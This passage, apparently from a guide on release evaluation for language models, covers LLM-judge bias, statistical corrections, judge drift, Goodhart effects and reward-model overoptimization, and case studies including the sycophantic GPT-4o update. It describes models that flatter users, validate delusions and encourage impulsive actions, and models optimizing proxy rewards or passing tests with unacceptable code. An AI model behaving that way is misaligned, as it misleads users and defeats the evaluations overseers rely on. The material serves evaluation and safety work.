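*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column uses a method that needs labels from each model's own replies.

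| Subject | True lead | Raw judge | Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | PPI++, each model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and even the best method greatly exaggerated the lead. In mathematics, the judge's Youden indices for the two models didn't differ significantly, but using the same error rates for both still produced a confident result in favour of Qwen when the models were almost equal. A non-significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using one model's rates for the other.

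### Grading the candidate's own replies

The most direct check is for people to grade random samples of the candidate's and the incumbent's replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the worked example, with 300 replies from each version, about 60 of the incumbent's and 78 of the candidate's would be bad. The judge's measured specificity would fall by 25 points, with a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 replies from each version, the standard error would be about 13 points and the result much less certain.

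The team should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each version, because overall agreement hides most of the change. In the example, the judge's agreement with people falls only seven points, from 92% of the incumbent's replies to 85% of the candidate's. A judge that passed every reply would still agree with people on 74% of the candidate's. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, falls from 0.75 to 0.56. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 points for all of them.

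Breaking the results down by slice, such as language, task or reply length, also helps. Three hundred replies spread over ten slices leave about eight bad ones in each, too few to measure specificity, so the team should start with two or three features that seem likely to affect the judge. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, then correcting the score within each group. In the example, this would work even with labels from the incumbent's replies, because the judge's error rate on short bad replies is the same for both versions, as is its error rate on long ones. The correction fails if fluency also affects the judge's error rates and the team groups replies only by length.

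Routine spot checks are often too small to show whether the judge still agrees with people. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox engineers reviewed 5–10% of the regression suite by hand for each release. For a suite of 300 items, that would be 15 to 30 replies, perhaps four to eight of them bad. Such a review can catch a broken judge prompt, but would often miss a fall in specificity from 80% to 55%. Dropbox also labelled fresh samples every few weeks to track how well its judges agreed with people.

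### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Once people have graded some of the candidate's replies, the team can use those grades to correct the judge's average over many more. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Let $h$ be the share of the labelled replies that people pass, $j$ the share of those same replies that the judge passes, and $j_{all}$ the share the judge passes among all the candidate's replies. The estimate is

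$$\hat\theta=h+\lambda\,(j_{all}-j)$$

Suppose people pass 76% of 300 labelled replies, while the judge passes 83% of those and 82% of all 10,000. The labelled replies seem slightly better than the rest, so the original method, which sets $\lambda=1$, estimates that people would pass $76+(82-83)=75\%$ of all 10,000. Judging more replies reduces the random error without adding bias, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, but the number of human labels still limits the precision.

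A refinement, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the random error as small as possible. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In the worked example it is about 0.65. With 300 labelled candidate replies and 10,000 judged ones, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error of the candidate's score |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.5 points |
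| Rogan-Gladen with the candidate's own error rates | 3.7 points |
| PPI | 2.3 points |
| PPI++ | 2.1 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is now accurate on average, but its estimates vary more than those from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two replies. On an easier benchmark, the correction did better than human labels alone. With PPI++, 300 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 440 would without a judge. If the team labels 300 replies from each version, with each version answering different requests, human labels alone would typically give a difference of −6 points with a margin of error of 6.7, which leaves open whether the candidate is worse. PPI++ reduces the margin to 5.1, which is enough to show that the candidate is worse.

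The saving is smaller when the judge is weak. In Jiapeng Li's coding comparisons, 80 tasks with test results for both versions gave a 95% interval 14.9 points wide. PPI++ narrowed it only to 14.2, and the original PPI widened it to 19.8. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where their results differ, and the judges were poor at recognising those.

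The two corrections also fail under different conditions. Rogan-Gladen can use a labelled set with an unusual share of bad replies, such as a collection of hard cases, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in the replies being scored. PPI requires the average gap between the judge and people to be the same in the labelled sample as in the replies being scored. In the example, people and the judge both passed 80% of the incumbent's replies, so using those labels with PPI would give a correction of zero and wrongly leave the candidate's score at 82%. A random sample of the candidate's current replies works for both methods.

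### Which replies mislead judges

LLM judges became common after Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which also documented that these judges tend to favour longer replies, replies in a particular position and their own writing. Length now seems to matter less. *Reliability without Validity* found very little length bias in any of its 21 judges, whereas studies from 2023 had reported large effects.

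But a judge that ignores length can still miss errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested judges on edits that left the quality being graded unchanged and on small edits that altered it. Reliable judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the quality was unchanged, but only 0.319 for changing it when they should have. The paper also found that surface features alone could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, so a judge can agree with many human labels without checking the content.

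Errors by stronger models may be harder to spot. In Jiapeng Li's study of 35 coding agents, judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. On the same tasks, false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The pattern appeared again on those tasks with eight configurations of another agent. A drop in specificity as large as the one in the worked example is therefore realistic between very different models, though the drop would probably be smaller between most successive releases.

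Some of those failed patches may have been fine, because SWE-bench's tests have known faults. A separate model that saw the official repair disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. This rate was no higher for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern. The effect on release decisions was modest. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement when the tests were inconclusive, and in 6 of those 8 the test results also leaned towards the newer version.

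*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges inflate the scores of models weaker than themselves. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two seem opposed, because a weak model gives a judge more wrong answers to pass by mistake. Its total score can be inflated even if the judge catches a larger share of its errors. The judge in this study also marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones, and marked right answers as wrong when it didn't know them.

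LLM judges may favour related models partly because they make the same mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may pass clinical errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise. Measurements of this bias are mixed. In 14 comparisons on web tasks, Jiapeng Li found that judges significantly favoured their own family in two and were significantly harsher on it in one. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found an apparent preference for related models, but it disappeared after controlling for the type of error. A team that switches its product to another company's model should check for bias in either direction.

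Judges also do worse in some specialised fields, and using a specialised judge doesn't always help. In the same clinical study, a medically trained version of Gemma performed worse than the ordinary version, particularly on medication doses. But Dropbox found that it needed specialised judges for some languages and technical subjects.

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber its correct warnings, as with the lookup tool for outdated answers. If 5% of cases contained a dangerous action, 63% of the best clinical judge's warnings would be correct. At 1%, only 25% would be correct, because each dangerous case would be matched by 99 safe ones instead of 19. People therefore need to confirm the warnings before the team counts them as failures.

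### When the judge itself changes

A judge's verdicts can also shift when the provider updates the model or the team edits the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open judges score the same research proposals. Qwen's scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma became stricter on hand-picked test cases, but not clearly on ordinary proposals. Mistral's new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

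The Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so reading a few of them wouldn't have revealed the fault. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version of the judge could still distinguish good from bad in code reviews, so a judge that works for one task may fail on another.

*Anchor replies* help detect such changes. They are a fixed set of replies with human labels, which the current judge regrades at each run. Since the replies and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the verdicts must come from the judge. Zhang and Yang use about 200 judge calls on such a set to choose a response:

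| Change on the anchors | Response |
|---|---|
| The average moves but the order stays the same | Recalibrate the scores |
| Replies change places more than they do between repeated runs | Rescore everything with the new judge |
| Most replies get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Some verdicts change between runs even when the judge stays the same. In the clinical study, repeated judgments agreed 93.4% of the time, which would mean about 13 changes among 200 anchors. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 20 verdicts change and 17 of them go from fail to pass, the judge has almost certainly become more lenient ($p=0.003$).

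Frequent checks of the anchors make a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) simulated a common method that repeats a significance test on recent data after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative adds up evidence in a way that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks. It detected a change of judge model in all 60 runs. When a stricter judge prompt lowered the product's scores, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

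Anchors can't detect the failure in the worked example, because the replies to be graded have changed but the judge hasn't. It would give the incumbent's old replies the same verdicts as before. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a fixed judge can lose agreement with people in this way as users, policies or cases change. The team should add newly labelled replies from each candidate to the anchors, and rerun the whole set after editing the judge's prompt, since a change that fixes known mistakes can cause new ones.

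When a team is deciding whether to release a new model, the same version of the judge should grade both the new model and the current one. If the current model's score came from an older version of the judge, some of the difference between the two scores could come from the change in the judge rather than a change in quality.

### Criteria that shift as people grade

Human grades can shift too. People need criteria to grade replies, but grading replies changes their view of what the criteria should be. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). For example, someone might at first pass any support reply that states the refund policy correctly. After reading 50 replies that never explain how to claim the refund, they may start failing replies that leave this out.

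If a grader becomes stricter over time and grades the incumbent's replies first, the candidate will look worse even if it is just as good. The judge will also seem to have become too lenient, because it still follows the old rubric. To avoid this, the team can refine the criteria on a trial batch, write down the final rubric, and then use it to grade everything, including the trial batch. The team should record the rubric version with each label. If the rubric changes later, the team has to relabel the anchors before comparing the judge's agreement with earlier results.

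A disagreement may also mean that the judge and the reference labels are based on different criteria. Jiapeng Li had judges grade customer-service conversations from τ-bench, where an attempt is successful if the database ends up in the right state. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Under the written policy, an agent shouldn't call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, and GPT-4o did it much less often. The database check doesn't test for this, but the judge cited the rule in about a third of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation.

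The team first has to decide whether the rule matters, because more labels under the same standard wouldn't settle this disagreement. Grading some replies twice shows how much disagreement to expect even when people share a standard. On 84 web tasks in another dataset Li used, two experts agreed 89% of the time, so some of the LLM judge's apparent errors were probably mistakes or judgement calls by the human grader.

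### What a second judge can show

Grading the same replies with another judge is cheap and shows whether a result depends on the choice of judge. Sheahan and Carroll, whose work on predicting failure rates is described in "Finding test items that are out of date", also used WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. They used a judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 series to check each model's replies to 10,000 prompts for any misaligned behaviour. When they replaced it with a judge based on o3, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, and the rank correlation was 0.97.

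This makes it unlikely that the ranking came from a quirk of one judge. But both judges are OpenAI models, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the original judge may have favoured other OpenAI models. The second judge could share that bias. A stable ranking of 15 models is also weak evidence that a judge can reliably compare two close versions. The judges in Jiapeng Li's study ranked 35 coding agents roughly as the tests did, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, but reached a different release decision in 11 of 60 comparisons.

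Judges can agree most when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of the candidate's good replies and fail 55% of its bad ones. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 80% of replies, and both pass 53 of the 260 bad replies in every thousand. If their errors are identical, they agree on every reply, and both pass 117 of the bad ones.

Combining judges therefore helps only to the extent that their errors differ. On the τ-bench conversations, some judges favoured Claude, while GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o. Requiring three of four judges to pass a conversation cut the error in the comparison to 2.7 points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks. On the coding tasks, the judges tended to make similar mistakes, and a majority vote of three didn't remove the bias.

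A second LLM judge from another company can help people choose which replies to read, because when two judges using the same rubric disagree, at least one must be wrong. But people should also grade a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree, because mistakes the judges share don't show up as disagreements.

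## Checking whether the score still tracks what users need

A team can approve a worse version even when its LLM judge agrees with careful human graders on every reply, because the judge and the graders follow the same rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong thing, a better judge or more labels will only help the team measure the wrong thing more precisely. To find this fault, the team has to compare the score with something outside the rubric, such as whether customers solved their problems.

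### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. It calls what you want the goal, $G$, and what you measure the metric, $M$. For a release gate, $M$ is the rubric score, and every choice the team makes to raise the score puts pressure on it.

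*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a metric is the goal plus some error, so choosing a high score also selects for a large error. Suppose a rubric gives credit for a friendly tone, which has nothing to do with solving the customer's problem. If $G$ and the error are independent and normally distributed, a version whose score is $m$ points above average is expected to be better by

$$m\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

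If true quality accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores, a 6-point lead in score reflects, on average, a 4-point lead in true quality. The higher-scoring version is still more likely to be better, so this effect makes gains smaller but doesn't reverse them.

A score that tracked what users need in past data can stop doing so when tuning pushes replies outside the range of that data, and further tuning can then make the replies worse. This is called *extremal Goodhart*. Suppose past replies ran from 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones helped customers more. A team that keeps tuning for a score based on that pattern may end up with 600-word replies, which customers don't finish reading.

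*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a team changes something that was correlated with good results but didn't cause them. Replies that link to a help page may solve more problems because a link and a solution are both more likely when a page exists for the problem. A prompt that requires a link in every reply raises the score without solving more problems.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that people in India began breeding cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. A contractor paid per closed ticket might tune the assistant to close tickets early.

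These effects often occur together, but they need different checks. The team can lower its estimate of a gain to account for regressional error. It can look for extremal failures by reading replies with unusual lengths or styles. To test for a causal mistake, it can change only the suspect feature, such as the link, and see whether outcomes improve.

### How true quality falls while a score rises

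In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a team can optimize a score before it does harm. They studied *reward models*, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use these models to train language models. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers treated the preferences of a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them.

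The researchers then optimised replies against the small models in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher rewards. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original. The gold reward followed

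$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation erodes it. For best-of-n, $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the first formula gives:

| Replies to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
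| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Proxy decoupling begins at about 147 replies, when the small reward model's score keeps rising but the true reward starts to fall. The best of 60,000 replies is hardly better than the best of four. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. The decline was smaller with larger reward models and more training comparisons. The researchers attributed the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart.

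The experiment used GPT-3 models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also acknowledge that they treated the gold labels as the truth, so the experiment leaves out the fault this section is about, which is that real labels can differ from what people want. A team that picks among 20 prompts applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning does, and is probably still on the rising part of the curve unless someone has already trained the model on a similar score.

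*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for reply length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias from a score is not enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed mathematically that a higher score still indicates a better result when errors are normally distributed. It also showed that if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the correlation between score and goal can become negative among the top scores.

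### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a version that did well on almost every measure but was worse for users. OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them into one model. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

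One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that a model trained on several rewards improves on whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 formulas, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, as happens with thumbs ratings in a chat product.

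The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because its measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would also tend to do well in the test.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no release evaluation tested for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

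Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were concerned about tone and style. Citing four employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that users in the A/B test preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, that team called it sycophantic, and managers approved it to prioritise engagement. Lambert, writing months earlier, attributed the problem to a training and evaluation error rather than a deliberate attempt to increase engagement.

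The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then changed its release rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test was favourable. Before the incident, the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for problems such as hallucination and deception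 mainly tracked progress. OpenAI also added sycophancy evaluations, planned an early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

A team without OpenAI's resources can still copy one precaution by testing the combined version as thoroughly as each part, because small losses can add up within one release as they do over several.

### Less waiting for slightly worse answers

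A gate can also measure the right qualities but weigh them wrongly. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default *reasoning effort* to high. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Some users complained that the model occasionally took so long to answer that the app seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less delay on most tasks. It also avoided the very long waits and used less of each user's allowance.

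Anthropic made medium effort the default on March 4 and explained why in the app. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 it reversed the change, which it called the wrong tradeoff, because users said they would rather have the more intelligent default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

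The tests had detected the loss, but they couldn't show how much users would mind it. Suppose the tests show that medium effort saves 20 seconds per task and causes two more failures per hundred tasks. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how long the user spends on each failure. If it's five minutes, the extra failures add an average of 6 seconds per task, and medium effort is still worth using. If it's an hour of debugging, they add 72 seconds, which is more than medium effort saves.

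The evidence about what users wanted is also imperfect. The caching fault described earlier began on March 26, so some of the later complaints may have been about that. Most people kept the medium setting, which could mean that they were satisfied with it or that they never looked at it. A team planning such a trade-off can ask users beforehand how much delay they would accept to avoid a failure, or measure the time from the first request to a finished task, which includes time spent waiting and fixing mistakes.

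### A medical trial in which good models didn't help people

In the GPT-4o and Claude Code cases, the evidence of harm came largely from complaints. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured outcomes directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, ten in all, and asked what care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some participants were randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to help them. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a website they trusted.

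When the models worked alone from the full description, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

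The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. More loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,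 and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two common kinds of offline test failed to predict these results. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions matched to the scenarios. A model could score above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which its users scored below 20%. In the second, the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did not do well in the same scenarios as real people. A team that tests its assistant on simulated customers should therefore check whether they fail in the same situations as real customers.

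The trial took place in 2024, and current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also only imagining their illness. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would improve results for users or only widen the gap. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), the senior author, Adam Mahdi, compares testing with real users to clinical trials for new medicines.

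Trials like this can detect a difference between two versions of a product only if it is large. With 600 answers for each version and a success rate near 34%, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 7 percentage points.

### Code that passes tests and code that people would use

In programming, test scores can be checked against whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

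METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions from 35 points to 24, with a standard error of 2.7. The comparison still puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments.

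The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which the tests don't check, and others because the code broke something or didn't solve the problem. The second group suggests that the tests were incomplete even as a check of whether the code worked. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit in which 68 of 877 test-passing changes failed once the auditors ran all the developers' tests. More tests would catch such failures, but they wouldn't make badly written code acceptable.

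METR found hints that the gap isn't constant, so it may not cancel out when a gate compares two versions. GPT-5's changes had notably worse style than those of the Anthropic models, so its test scores probably overstated its quality relative to theirs. Acceptance also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak and mostly disappeared when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

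A maintainer's approval is only a stand-in for code that works well. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster, and nine had no significant benefit or made it slower. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times higher for the agents' changes, though most of those fixes came from the agent that wrote the original change.

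Teams can also measure how long people take to finish their work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recalls METR's earlier finding that AI tools made experienced developers 20% slower in the first half of 2025, when the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. That result is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models speed developers up, but by an uncertain amount, because many developers now refuse to work without AI and so stay out of the experiment.

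Comparing two models avoids this problem, since everyone gets AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, but a product team could use the same design to compare a candidate model with its current one.

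### Comparing the score with blind opinions and later results

If users or testers dislike a candidate version that scores well, the team should collect requests where the candidate's reply scored higher on the rubric but a user or tester preferred the incumbent's. Experts who haven't seen the rubric then compare the two replies, in random order and without labels, and say which would leave the customer better off. If they choose the incumbent's reply in 40 of 60 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation ($p\approx0.01$), and their reasons should point to a missing or misweighted criterion.

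The experts also need a random sample of replies, because such pairs can't show how often the fault matters. The team should mix in some replies it already knows to be good. The experts may reject many of these, as METR's maintainers did, and the rejection rate shows how strict the experts are.

Later results can show that a reply only looked good. Suppose the candidate model leads by 4 points on the rubric and gets a larger share of thumbs-up, but 22% of its customers write again about the same problem within seven days, compared with 18% for the current model. With 2,000 customers in each group, that difference is more than three standard errors. The candidate's replies may sound more certain that the problem is solved.

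Results measured later, such as return visits, still need interpretation. When a customer returns to a support assistant, it often means the assistant failed. Users returned more often to HH, but people may return to a general chatbot because its replies are useful or because they are flattering. Return visits therefore can't settle a dispute about sycophancy, but checking whether users acted on false information could.

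The team should also choose *guardrail metrics*, measures that a candidate must not worsen by more than a set margin, even if it improves on others. The non-inferiority test described earlier can check whether a candidate stays within that margin. To measure sycophancy, for example, the team can ask the model a factual question once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, then count how often the model accepts the wrong answer. A guardrail loses its value if engineers tune prompts to pass it, because it then becomes another target.

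### Looking at the top of the score range

Decoupling should appear first among the highest scores, because optimisation pushes replies there. To check, the team needs conversations with both a rubric score and a later outcome. It groups them by score and compares the outcomes:

| Rubric score | Customers whose problem was solved |
|---|---|
| 60–69 | 52% |
| 70–79 | 61% |
| 80–89 | 70% |
| 90–100 | 66% |

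Higher-scoring replies solve more problems up to a score of 89, but fewer above that. With 1,500 conversations in each of the top two groups, the 4-point fall in the share of problems solved has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it is probably real. The overall correlation would still be clearly positive, so a team that looked only at that would keep trying to raise the score.

The average outcome in each group is a more reliable check than the correlation among the top scores. Because the top scores are so close together, their correlation with the outcome is lower than the correlation across all scores, even when nothing is wrong. If score and outcome are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation within the top tenth of scores is only about 0.29.

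Harder requests could also cause a fall at the highest scores, for instance if the rubric gives long technical replies higher scores and technical problems are harder to solve. The team should therefore repeat the comparison within each type of request. It should also include the candidate's replies, since the incumbent may never have produced the kind of reply that the rubric overrates.

### Which goal the score should track

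All these checks assume that the team knows what users need, and people disagree about that. Some people think a team should give users what they like, because users are the best judges of a reply. Ratings are also quick to collect and spare the company from deciding what is good for other people. But users can't mark a reply down for being wrong if they don't know the right answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites 2023 Anthropic research in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic replies over more accurate ones.

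Another standard is what users approve of later, when they know how things turned out. OpenAI moved towards this after the GPT-4o incident. It works well for confident wrong answers, because users eventually find out that the answers were wrong. It works less well when the product has influenced users' later opinions. For example, someone whose suspicions a chatbot has confirmed for months may approve of it more than they did at first.

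The third standard is users' welfare, whether or not they approve. In the Oxford trial, doctors applied it by deciding which level of care each patient needed. It is easiest to defend where experts agree and mistakes are dangerous. In personal or political conversations, someone has to decide what is good for the user, and OpenAI concedes that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. Part of its response is to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, but that brings back the first problem for people who would choose flattery.

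For a refund request, the three standards nearly always give the same result, so a team needn't decide which one is right. They give different results when people ask about their health, their relationships or their own ideas. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn GPT-4o was a better assistant for most tasks and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. If so, the reasonable course is to judge most slices by later approval, and to use welfare for those where a pleasant wrong answer could do serious harm.

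### When testers object and the numbers look good

The GPT-4o incident is a strong argument for letting testers block a release. They noticed a problem that no metric covered, and waiting would have done little harm. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos as saying, "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos says this is usually because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

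But people remember this case because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had doubts about updates that then caused no trouble. Lambert notes that slightly odd models are common and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them. AI company employees also use the products differently from most customers. The developer Willison saw OpenAI's use of "vibe checks" as further evidence that the whole industry relies on vibes.

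Whether to act on testers' objections depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidates are bad, and testers object to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of their 26 objections (31%) are correct. Holding back every candidate they object to is still worthwhile if releasing a bad version does more than 2.25 times as much harm as delaying a good one. That is likely for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users when the delay is a week, and much less likely if an objection permanently blocks the release.

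An objection from the testers should therefore delay a release but not cancel it. Meanwhile, the testers collect examples of what bothers them, and other reviewers compare the candidate's replies with the current model's without knowing which is which. If the reviewers share the concern, the team writes a test for it and fixes the candidate. If the reviewers can't tell the versions apart even on examples the testers picked, the team has good reason to release the candidate.

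## Replaying production conversations through a candidate before release

Testers can try only a limited number of requests before a release, and they choose those requests themselves. In a replay, the candidate model answers a large random sample of recent production requests, so the test inputs are current and roughly match the mix of requests in production. Nobody has to write reference answers, because the graders look for faults in the replies. Williams and colleagues mainly studied how well replays of recent traffic forecast a new model's behaviour. Their results on old public chats appear in "Finding test items that are out of date".

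### From a stored conversation to a forecast

Their method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the incumbent. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in an environment as close to production as possible.
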